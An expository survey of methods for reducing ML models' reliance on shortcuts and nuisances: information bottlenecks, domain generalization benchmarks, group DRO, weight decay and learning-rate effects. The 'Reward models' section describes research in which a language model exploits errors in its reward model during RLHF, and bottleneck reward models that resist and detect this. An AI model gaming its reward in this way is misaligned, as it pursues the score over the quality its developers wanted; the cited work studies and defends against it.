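The usual method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), comes from a 2017 paper by Alexander Alemi and colleagues. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of Z. Training adds random noise, z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier predicts the label from the noisy z. The loss for one example is

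−log q(y|z) + β × KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, in which q(y|z) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. In the second term, p(z|x) is the distribution of noisy vectors that the encoder produces for input x, and r(z) is the prior, which is the same for every input and usually standard normal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from p(z|x) with a code designed for r(z).

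The average penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z) because

I(X;Z) = average KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] − KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

where p(z) is the distribution of z over all inputs. The last term is hard to compute but can't be negative, so leaving it out can only overstate the information.

With a standard normal prior, each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the penalty, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the coordinate is then pure noise. Suppose an encoder with a single coordinate places every sound bracket at μ = −2 and every defective one at μ = 2, with σ = 1. The penalty is 2.9 bits, although z carries at most one bit of information about which of the two positions a bracket was given.

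Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed a bottleneck variant (CEB) that gives each class its own prior, centred on a mean learned in training. The resulting penalty bounds I(X;Z|Y), the information Z holds about the input beyond the label, so it penalizes only variation within a class. In the bracket example the penalty is zero, because a lamp that agreed with the label in every photograph would add nothing to it.

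Turning an existing classifier into a CEB model takes little work. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) removed the network's last layer, added noise with σ = 1 to the output and trained a linear classifier on the result. Averaged over the noise, the CEB penalty is half the squared distance between an example's encoding and the mean of its class. Because the noise has a fixed size, examples that lie closer together are harder to tell apart, which is not the case in a noiseless representation.

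A coefficient e^(−ρ) multiplies the penalty, so a lower ρ means stronger compression. The coefficient is 0.0025 at ρ = 6, 0.14 at ρ = 2 and 1 at ρ = 0. These values correspond to a β of 0.0025, 0.12 and 0.5 in the previous section's objective.

Strong compression can stop a network from learning anything, because at the start of training the representation Z contains too little useful information to offset the penalty. Fischer and Alemi therefore began with weak compression (ρ = 100) and lowered ρ gradually. Even so, their ResNet-50 networks failed to learn ImageNet at ρ = 0. A ResNet-152 succeeded only with a lower learning rate and no weight decay, and reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 78–81% at the best compression levels.

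### Measuring information in ordinary networks

An ordinary network adds no noise, so the same input always gives the same Z. If Z is continuous, I(X;Z) is generally infinite, because an exact real number has unlimited digits to encode the input. On a finite dataset, I(X;Z) is finite but not useful. If 10,000 photographs all have different vectors, each vector identifies its photograph, so I(X;Z) is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits whether the network has learned to detect cracks or still has random weights.

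Rounding Z makes the quantity finite, but its value then depends on how coarsely one rounds. Rounding also makes training difficult. *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025) explains in its review of earlier work that the information in a discrete Z stays constant as the weights change slightly and then jumps, which gives gradient descent almost no guidance.

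Estimating information from samples can also produce large errors. Fischer cites a result that the error is of the order of 2^I / √N, where I is the number of bits measured on N training examples. With 10,000 examples and an estimate of 10 bits, this is 1,024 / 100, or about 10 bits, so the error could be as large as the estimate.

Adding noise makes I(X;Z) finite, but the penalty is only an upper bound on it. A low penalty guarantees that Z holds little information about X, while a high one may only mean that the prior fits badly. The guarantee also requires the noise, which Fischer and Alemi turn off for testing. Their experiments therefore show the effect of training with a bottleneck, which is not quite the same as the effect of using a representation with few bits.

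### Corrupted images and difficult photographs

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ρ between −1 and 5. Those that trained successfully were 93.9–95.1% accurate on ordinary test images, about the same as a network without a bottleneck (94.4%). They compared only two compression levels on corrupted images. The mean corruption error, which is scaled relative to a reference network, was 61.2 at ρ = 5 and 52.0 at ρ = 0. This difference should be treated with caution because they also report that every network with ρ below 1 collapsed to guessing, and a network that guesses could not have scored 52.0. The training augmentations also included changes in brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions in the test.

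The ImageNet experiments are more thorough. Fischer and Alemi trained six ordinary networks and 80 with bottlenecks, then tested them on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths, while ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that trigger common weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as reliance on texture. The table shows error rates in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for CEB.

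| Network | ρ | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 4 | 24.0 → 22.8 | 60.9 → 56.9 | 96.8 → 94.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 94.2 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 3 | 21.8 → 20.2 | 48.9 → 45.5 | 89.8 → 88.1 |
| ResNet-152, no augmentation | 3 | 22.4 → 21.6 | 56.8 → 51.9 | 93.4 → 91.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 87.1 → 86.5 |
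| ResNet-152, double width | 2 | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 84.6 → 82.0 |

The bottleneck reduced errors on corrupted images for every network, by 1.8 to 4.9 points. Data augmentation alone had a larger effect, reducing the ResNet-50's error from 60.9% to 50.8%. With augmentation, the bottleneck's benefit for standard-width networks fell by more than half, which suggests that the two methods remove some of the same sensitivities. In the ResNet-152 without augmentation, the bottleneck helped most with pixelation (error fell from 64.9% to 53.4%) and hardly at all with defocus blur (58.3% to 57.7%).

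Some of the improvement may only reflect higher general accuracy, since errors on clean images also fell. Fischer and Alemi chose ρ for the table by clean test accuracy, which gave each bottleneck the best of ten attempts against a single ordinary network. But they also compared the ordinary network with the bottleneck network closest to it in clean accuracy. The bottleneck network was still more accurate on average at all five corruption strengths, so general accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

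These results fit the theory for nuisances, because noise and pixelation do not depend on what the image shows. ImageNet-A is closer to a test of shortcuts, and even the best network misclassified more than 80% of the images in it.

### Misleading gradients

Much of the early enthusiasm for bottlenecks came from results on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input to cause a mistake. Attackers usually choose these changes by following the gradient of the model's loss. Under one such attack on ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi found that a ResNet-50 was 19.8% accurate with a bottleneck and 0.3% accurate without one.

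A model can also resist an attack because its gradient points the attacker in the wrong direction, even though images that would fool it exist nearby. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found strong signs of this in VIB models trained on handwritten digits. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every image solid grey. No model should then do better than guessing, at 10% accuracy, but the VIB models did. With a smaller limit of 0.2, repeating a multi-step attack from a larger number of random starting points reduced their accuracy to zero.

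Korshunova and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a combination of stronger attacks. Ordinary networks scored 0% and the best CEB network scored 15.8%, but networks trained identically from different random starts varied widely. The researchers considered it unresolved whether bottlenecks make models more robust to attacks. Their findings don't undermine the ImageNet-C results, because ImageNet-C's corruptions are fixed in advance and don't use gradients.

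More recent trials with pretrained models leave the question open. Weingarten and colleagues trained bottlenecks on top of frozen encoders to classify ImageNet images and the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, repeating each setting five times. VIB and CEB models resisted attacks better than ordinary classifiers, including attacks that altered the wording of reviews, but they were mostly less accurate on unaltered data. By contrast, clean accuracy improved when Fischer and Alemi trained whole networks. A bottleneck on a frozen encoder can only discard information, whereas one trained with the encoder can also change what the encoder learns. Weingarten and colleagues proposed a method that also discourages the classifier from becoming too confident. It was consistently more accurate than VIB and CEB, and in one case more accurate than ordinary training.

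Language researchers have used the same design. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) inserts a bottleneck layer directly after BERT's output. The layer is meant to filter out features that an attacker could easily change, while keeping what BERT learned in pretraining.

### New domains

A model that handles blur may still fail on images from a new place or in a new style. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) presents DomainBed, a test suite that measures this on seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues. A model is trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out.

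Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, tested a bottleneck on this suite. Their method, IIB, maximises

I(Z;Y) − λ × I(Y;D|Z) − β × I(X;Z)

where D is the domain. The middle term is the information that D adds about the label once Z is known. If it is large, the same Z means different things in different domains, as colour does in Coloured MNIST. To estimate it, the researchers trained two classifiers on Z, one of which also received the domain as an input, and measured how much better that one did.

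IIB averaged 64.9% accuracy across the seven datasets, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other twelve methods in the paper's comparison. The paper reports the gain over earlier methods as both 0.7 and 0.9 points, but only 0.9 matches the scores. The comparison also leaves out CORAL, a method without a bottleneck that matches feature statistics across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had measured 65.0% for CORAL under the same selection rule, so IIB did not improve on the best method available.

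| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 36.7 | 39.7 | 39.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| VLCS | 77.2 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Office-Home | 65.7 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 41.4 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| DomainNet | 40.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 |

Li, Shen and colleagues report using a ResNet-18 for IIB on VLCS and PACS, while the ERM and CORAL scores come from a larger ResNet-50. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz switched ERM from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, its average across the suite rose by almost four points, more than from any change of algorithm. IIB might therefore have scored higher than ERM and CORAL if all three had used the same network.

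Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), does well on DomainBed when researchers tune it carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare 14 algorithms with equal effort. They concluded that none beat ERM by more than one point on average, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points in their table, and that no improvement was statistically significant. Teterwak et al. (2023) also observe in *ERM++* that well-tuned ERM can outperform most methods designed for new domains, and they look for ways to improve it further.

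### How model selection affects the comparison

The scores also depend on how researchers choose among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules.

| Rule for choosing a model | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out data from the training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Best when each training domain in turn is left out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Best on data from the test domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

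The IIB comparison uses the second rule. Changing the rule moves ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, several times the disputed gain. The third rule is not a fair test of a method because it uses data that a developer facing an unknown shift would not have.

Model selection matters most when a shortcut works in the validation data. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does on held-out data from the training environments, so selecting on that data picks the wrong model even if training has produced the right one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this is a major reason why many methods score lower on DomainBed than in their original papers. On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 52.0% when researchers selected models using held-out training-environment data and 67.7% when they could use test data.

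A bottleneck adds another setting to choose, β. When Li, Shen and colleagues raised β from 0.0001 to 0.001 on Rotated MNIST, with a linear classifier and λ = 100, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 61.1%. A developer with data only from the training domains can detect a collapse like this one, but can't easily tell which β removes a shortcut.

### Correlations that disappear or reverse

Two other tests by Li, Shen and colleagues more closely resemble the example of the lamp in the bracket factory. In the first, each of ten digits has its own colour, which appears on all its images in one training environment and on 90% in the other. The test images have random colours. In the second, half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs contain coloured lines specific to their class, and the test photographs contain none. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, where IB-ERM and IB-IRM are the bottleneck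 methods of Ahuja and colleagues.

| Method | Bottleneck | Coloured digits | Photographs with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 11.2 | 65.6 |
| IB-ERM | Yes | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| IRM | No | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| IB-IRM | Yes | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| IIB | Yes | 74.2 | 71.0 |

Adding a bottleneck helped both ERM and IRM on both datasets. The size of the gain over ERM on the digits is doubtful, because ERM did far better on a similar ten-digit dataset in the 2022 paper on conditional entropy minimisation, while IB-IRM scored the same. The gain on the lines was smaller, but the bottleneck alone added 4.1 points.

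These gains fit the theory, because the digit or object determines the label in both datasets. On the original Coloured MNIST, which has noisy labels, IIB scored 39.9% in DomainBed, against 40.3% for IRM, so adding a bottleneck to the invariance requirement did not help. Both scores are worse than guessing, and both are averages over three choices of test environment. Only one of these environments reverses a correlation that holds in the other two. In that environment, Deng and Jia's networks scored about 10% with and without a bottleneck.

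A trained bottleneck can also fail where an ideal one would succeed. Korshunova and colleagues built a task with two features. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign is right 90% of the time. The ideal code uses one bit to store the sign of the first feature and ignores the second. But a trained VIB classifier used both, and shifting the second feature by 1 was enough to cause mistakes. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suggested gradient training and the approximations in the loss as possibilities.

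### Reward models

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a bottleneck to a reward model to keep it reliable as the language model's answers drift away from the reward model's training data. Within the reward model, a language model encodes each answer as a noisy vector, and a small network computes the reward from that vector. The training loss is the standard loss for pairs of answers plus β times the two answers' KL penalties, both measured against the same normal prior.

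The researchers needed to know the true quality of each answer to measure the result, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model ranked pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these rankings, and in one version they deliberately reversed 25% of them. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against each smaller reward model.

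With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the reward kept rising late in training while the gold score fell, which means the language model was exploiting errors in the reward model. Reversed labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both the reward and the gold score kept rising, with or without reversed labels. In a separate test on real requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the answers of language models trained with InfoRM.

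The reversed labels are random, so a reward model can fit them only by memorising individual pairs, and a bottleneck should remove such pair-specific detail. The simulation is a weaker test of biases that the judges share. If the gold model favours long answers, it rewards length in both the training labels and the final scores, so the preference counts as correct.

Whether an ideal bottleneck would remove a length bias depends on how strong the bias is. If judges choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, knowing which answer is longer gives only 0.029 bits about their choice. Storing that comparison takes one bit, so on its own it is not worth keeping once β exceeds 0.029. If they choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, the threshold rises to 0.278. A bottleneck can therefore remove a weak shortcut, but it would also remove an equally weak sign of real quality.

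Developers can also use the compressed representation to detect the shift. Miao and colleagues found that when a language model begins to exploit the reward model, many of its answers become outliers in the bottleneck's representation, which did not happen in a reward model without a bottleneck. They used this to create an index that can help developers decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward model, measures how far each answer lies from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay much further away than normal ones and formed a separate group.

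Such a warning depends on the new inputs looking unusual to the model. A photograph of a cracked bracket under a white lamp might not trigger it, because a model that relies on the lamp could encode the photograph much like those of the thousands of undamaged brackets it saw in training.

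## How weight decay, noise and learning rate change reliance on shortcuts

An information bottleneck limits what a representation can hold, while weight decay limits the size of the weights, usually by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the training loss (an L2 penalty). Weight decay can reduce reliance on a shortcut by penalising memorisation, but it can also increase reliance, because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one.

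### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over θ: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss in g

In the bracket factory, a rule that follows the lamp has a low average loss but a very high loss on the 100 sound brackets in yellow light, so group DRO would penalise it heavily. The method needs a group label for every training example. In their implementation, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight that grows when the group's loss is high, and multiply each example's gradient by its group's weight.

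Like reweighting, group DRO has little effect once a network fits every training example, because all the group losses are then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped their networks from fitting the training set perfectly. On the image datasets, they either raised the L2 penalty from the usual 0.0001 to between 0.1 and 1 or trained for one pass through the data instead of 50 or 300. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

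| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

The penalty that helped group DRO on Waterbirds made ERM much worse because, as with models too small to memorise the minority, mistakes in a small group added little to the average loss. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that, without strong regularisation, group DRO does no better than ERM, but in their Waterbirds experiment it did 17 points better with default settings.

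Even with the strong penalty, the model generalised less well on small groups. The gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

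### How a penalty can create reliance

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a case in which the label g depends only on a core feature x and random noise. A spurious feature y is correlated with x but adds nothing about the label once x is known. To measure reliance, they combine the spurious part of one input with the core part x̃ of an unrelated input, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the first input's label:

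C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

This is like pasting a truck onto the background of a boat photograph and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". If y has no effect on the model's output, C is zero.

Without a penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise if the data determine a unique solution, which normally requires at least as many examples as input dimensions. The fitted weights then equal the true weights, which are zero for y, plus an error caused only by label noise. With many more examples than dimensions, C is also close to zero in almost every training run.

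To see what a penalty does, suppose that x and y are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the label is x plus noise. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives

core weight = (0.36 + λ) / D

spurious weight = 0.8λ / D

where D = (1 + λ)² − 0.64. C is 0.8 times the spurious weight.

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
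| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Because y carries some of the same information as x, the model can shrink its core weight and recover some of the lost accuracy with a small weight on y. C peaks at λ = 0.6. It falls after that only because the penalty shrinks the whole output, while the ratio of the weight on y to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.8. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would therefore not become less dependent on y under a very strong penalty.

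A penalty is useful only when data is limited, because it stops the model from fitting some of the label noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per input dimension and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the λ that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where C is still rising.

Suppose each input consists of 100 such pairs, the squares of the true weights sum to 1, the label noise has variance 1, and there are 1,000 training examples. Their formulas then give a minimum test loss of 1.16 at λ ≈ 0.2, compared with 1.25 without a penalty. C is 0.17 at that point and doesn't peak until λ ≈ 0.54. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out data would therefore select a model that relies on y.

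That model could still perform better after a shift. If x and y become independent at test time, the penalty causes a systematic error of 0.15 but reduces the error due to fitted label noise from 0.69 to 0.17, so the total error falls by about half. With 100,000 examples, the unpenalised model's error would be 0.006, and the same penalty would raise it to 0.13. C measures only systematic reliance, which is one part of the loss on shifted data.

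The result for λ = 0 also depends on y adding no information about the label. In the original Coloured MNIST, colour does add information once shape is known. If features and label are coded as +1 and −1, unpenalised regression gives colour a weight of 0.60 and shape 0.29.

Large networks can behave as if they had a penalty even without one. Bombari and Mondelli found that a wide two-layer network relied on spurious features even with λ close to zero. They explain this with a simpler model that applies a nonlinear function to many random combinations of the inputs and trains only the last layer. When this model is wide enough, it makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression with an additional penalty, whose size depends on the nonlinear function. With 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, the additional penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relied on the spurious features.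 For a nearly linear function, the additional penalty was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

### When a penalty helps

The two sets of results differ in capacity, objective and data. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues could memorise every exception to the shortcut. A strong penalty prevented this, and group DRO gave heavy weight to the remaining errors on minority groups, so using the core feature became the best way to lower the loss. In the regression with plentiful data, the model has too few weights to memorise much, and the average loss gives no extra weight to examples on which y misleads, so the penalty mainly spreads weight onto y. The results agree that a strong penalty increases reliance on the shortcut under ERM, as it did for the background in Waterbirds.

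A moderate penalty can help ERM when the core feature determines every label. Barsbey and colleagues varied the L2 penalty on a ten-digit Coloured MNIST in which colour was misleading in 2.5% of the 60,000 training images. On test images where colour was uninformative, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% across penalties. A moderate penalty probably helps because learning the digits requires smaller weights than memorising the 1,500 exceptions. A penalty strong enough to leave the exceptions misclassified would probably favour colour. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) uses similar reasoning to derive a bound. As the minority of examples with a misleading spurious feature grows, fitting it requires weights almost as large as fitting the whole dataset, and the classifier's spurious component has to shrink towards zero.

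*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) points out that weight penalties do not distinguish between shortcuts and useful features. It warns that an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, can favour a shortcut that combines several useful features. Suppose the label is the sum of four features and the shortcut equals that sum in training. The L1 penalty is 4 if the model uses the four features and 1 if it uses only the shortcut. An L2 penalty would instead lead to a weight of 0.8 on the shortcut and 0.2 on each feature.

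The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained small networks to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time. The shortcut had the same total strength whether it was concentrated in 4 inputs, like a coloured patch in a corner, or spread over 196, like a faint tint. The table shows each method's accuracy with the shortcut reversed, at the same training loss.

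| Method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| Plain gradient descent with a cap on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

AdamW, a widely used optimiser, shrinks the weights in a separate step from the gradient update, which in theory acts roughly like a cap B on the size of each weight. A hidden unit can then respond to a shortcut spread evenly over k inputs with a strength of at most B√k, or 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. An L2 penalty limits only the total size of the weights, so the number of inputs makes no difference. The third row supports this explanation, because capping each weight reproduced AdamW's results without the rest of AdamW. The experiment used one small task and kept the shortcut separate from the digit. In a deep network, how a shortcut is spread over the pixels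 may matter less than how each layer re-encodes it.

### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping prevents memorisation by ending training before the network has fitted the exceptions, but under ERM it can also end training before the network has learned the core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, after a certain number of steps, a two-layer convolutional network has learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core one, so it is correct only when the two agree. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) cites a related theorem showing that a linear classifier stopped at any finite time still uses the spurious feature, even when unlimited training would remove it, and that stronger correlations slow its removal.

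This explains why early stopping lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, and why some methods look for exceptions to the shortcut early in training. For example, Just Train Twice takes the examples that a first network gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that this approach assumes networks learn the spurious feature faster than the core one.

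*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared networks trained with and without early stopping. The two groups did about equally well after last-layer retraining, so longer training had not erased the core feature. The paper also found that group DRO improves on ERM largely by weighting the learned features better, and that it does not make the core feature much easier to decode.

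Dropout randomly switches off units during training, so that a network cannot depend on any one of them. The BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues used dropout at its default strength but still memorised the training set. None of the seven L2 penalties tried, between 0.01 and 10, helped BERT either. Stopping after 3 passes through the training set instead of 20 helped, but only when combined with group DRO. These results provide little evidence about stronger dropout.

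### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Barsbey and colleagues varied it on synthetic tasks, altered image datasets and ordinary photographs. They generally trained each network without weight decay until it fitted all the training data. The table shows the range of results across learning rates, with higher rates generally giving higher values. Accuracy is for test sets in which the shortcut is uninformative, except for CelebA, where it is worst-group accuracy. Activation compressibility measures how well a tenth of the values in a representation can approximate the whole representation.

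| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Prunability | Activation compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of binary strings, fully connected | 55.3–85.7% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Digit paired with a photograph, ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 | 0.29–0.34 |
| Bright digit beside a dim one, ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 | 0.16–0.26 |
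| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% | 0.34–0.61 | 0.27–0.58 |

The gain on CelebA was modest, and a fully connected network's result on the digit-and-photograph task hardly changed (35.2–35.4%). Robustness and compressibility generally improved together, but that does not mean compression made the networks robust. Some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy and prunability without making the activations sparser. Barsbey and colleagues take this as a strong sign that sparse activations are a by-product of high learning rates rather than the cause of the better accuracy.

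They also compared the learning rate with other training settings, using a ResNet-18. The table shows the highest accuracy in per cent, with the highest prunability in brackets. These two values can come from different strengths of the same setting.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | Digit and photograph | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 (0.80) | 47.5 (0.69) | 96.4 (0.80) |
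| L2 penalty | 89.7 (0.76) | 47.1 (0.62) | 97.1 (0.73) |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 (0.86) | 46.1 (0.85) | 95.9 (0.93) |
| Batch size | 90.3 (0.66) | 46.2 (0.53) | 96.6 (0.51) |
| Momentum | 91.2 (0.75) | 46.4 (0.67) | 95.7 (0.76) |
| Focal loss (stresses difficult examples) | 91.8 (0.65) | 40.4 (0.60) | 95.9 (0.66) |
| ASAM (seeks flat minima) | 91.0 (0.52) | 34.1 (0.77) | 95.8 (0.63) |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3 (0.87) | 48.3 (0.73) | 97.8 (0.89) |

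A well-chosen L2 penalty came close to a high learning rate in accuracy and beat it on the two-digit task, while L1 penalties gave the most prunable networks. A high learning rate, however, did well on both accuracy and prunability, and adding an L2 penalty improved accuracy further.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that high learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts by making the network confidently wrong about the exceptions. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, and large steps quickly make it very confident. Suppose a batch contains 95 ordinary examples, which fit the shortcut, and 5 exceptions. If the network gives the shortcut's label a probability of 73%, the exceptions account for 18% of the loss, and the ordinary examples push towards the shortcut about seven times as hard as the exceptions push against it. If the probability is 99.3%, the exceptions account for about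 98% of the loss and push about eight times as hard as the ordinary examples. The large updates that follow can break up the parts of the network that encode the shortcut. Spectral decoupling improved robustness in nearly the opposite way, by keeping the network from becoming confident.

In support of this, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. The timing also fits, since networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept almost all the benefit of a high learning rate if it was lowered after about 1,000 steps. The evidence is still mostly correlational. The team's theorem shows that exceptions come to dominate the loss as the network's confidence grows, but not that the network responds by learning the core feature instead of memorising the exceptions. The mechanism also needs exceptions in the training data, because without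 them the shortcut always predicts the correct training label.

### Noise along the shortcut direction

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, designed a method called SITAR for training data without exceptions. An encoder first turns each image into coordinates that should each capture a separate property, such as colour or the slant of a digit. SITAR measures how strongly each coordinate j correlates with the label, and uses the absolute correlation v_j to scale random noise:

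noisy coordinate = z_j + α × v_j × random noise

The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy coordinates and give similar outputs with and without the noise. For small α, this approximately adds a penalty proportional to α²v_j² times the squared sensitivity of the output to coordinate j, plus a term for the output's curvature. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.7 therefore gets 49 times the penalty weight of one with a correlation of 0.1.

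The table shows accuracy on the two-class Coloured MNIST with noisy labels, where recognising every digit would score about 75%.

| Colour matches label in training | ERM: familiar data | ERM: shifted data | SITAR: familiar data | SITAR: shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
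| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

When colour always matched the label, ERM got every shifted image wrong, while SITAR stayed at about 70% accuracy. Without a shortcut (first row), SITAR did worse than ERM on familiar data, scoring 69% compared with 74%, because the noise then affected useful coordinates.

Two ablations show that the method depends on aiming the noise. Accuracy on shifted data did not improve when noise of equal strength was added to every coordinate, or when the noise was aimed but the encoder mixed colour with other properties. Removing the requirement that outputs be similar also reduced SITAR to the level of ERM. In the approximation, the remaining penalty is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it may vanish once the classifier is confident.

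Results on photographs are weaker. When Pal and colleagues removed all minority examples from the Waterbirds training set, SITAR's worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ERM. They attribute this weak result to the fact that backgrounds are hard to isolate in a few coordinates. On CelebA, where the shortcut is easier to isolate, SITAR scored 58.9% and ERM 27.5%. On tissue slides from two new hospitals, SITAR scored 83.3% and ERM 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's variation between runs.

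### Knowing which direction to suppress

SITAR assumes that the coordinate most correlated with the label is the shortcut. This assumption holds in Coloured MNIST, where colour takes up one coordinate and shape is spread over several, each only weakly correlated with the label. It would fail in the bracket factory if cracks and the lamp each had their own coordinate. Cracks have a correlation of 1 with the label and the lamp 0.88, so SITAR would add stronger noise to the crack coordinate than to the lamp coordinate.

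No rule based only on the training data could always tell the core feature from the spurious one. If colour and label match in every image, the same data could come from a task in which shape is the core feature or from one in which colour is. SITAR would suppress colour in both tasks.

Group labels supply the missing information even when they are inexact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, for 64 groups in total. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO using these labels reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

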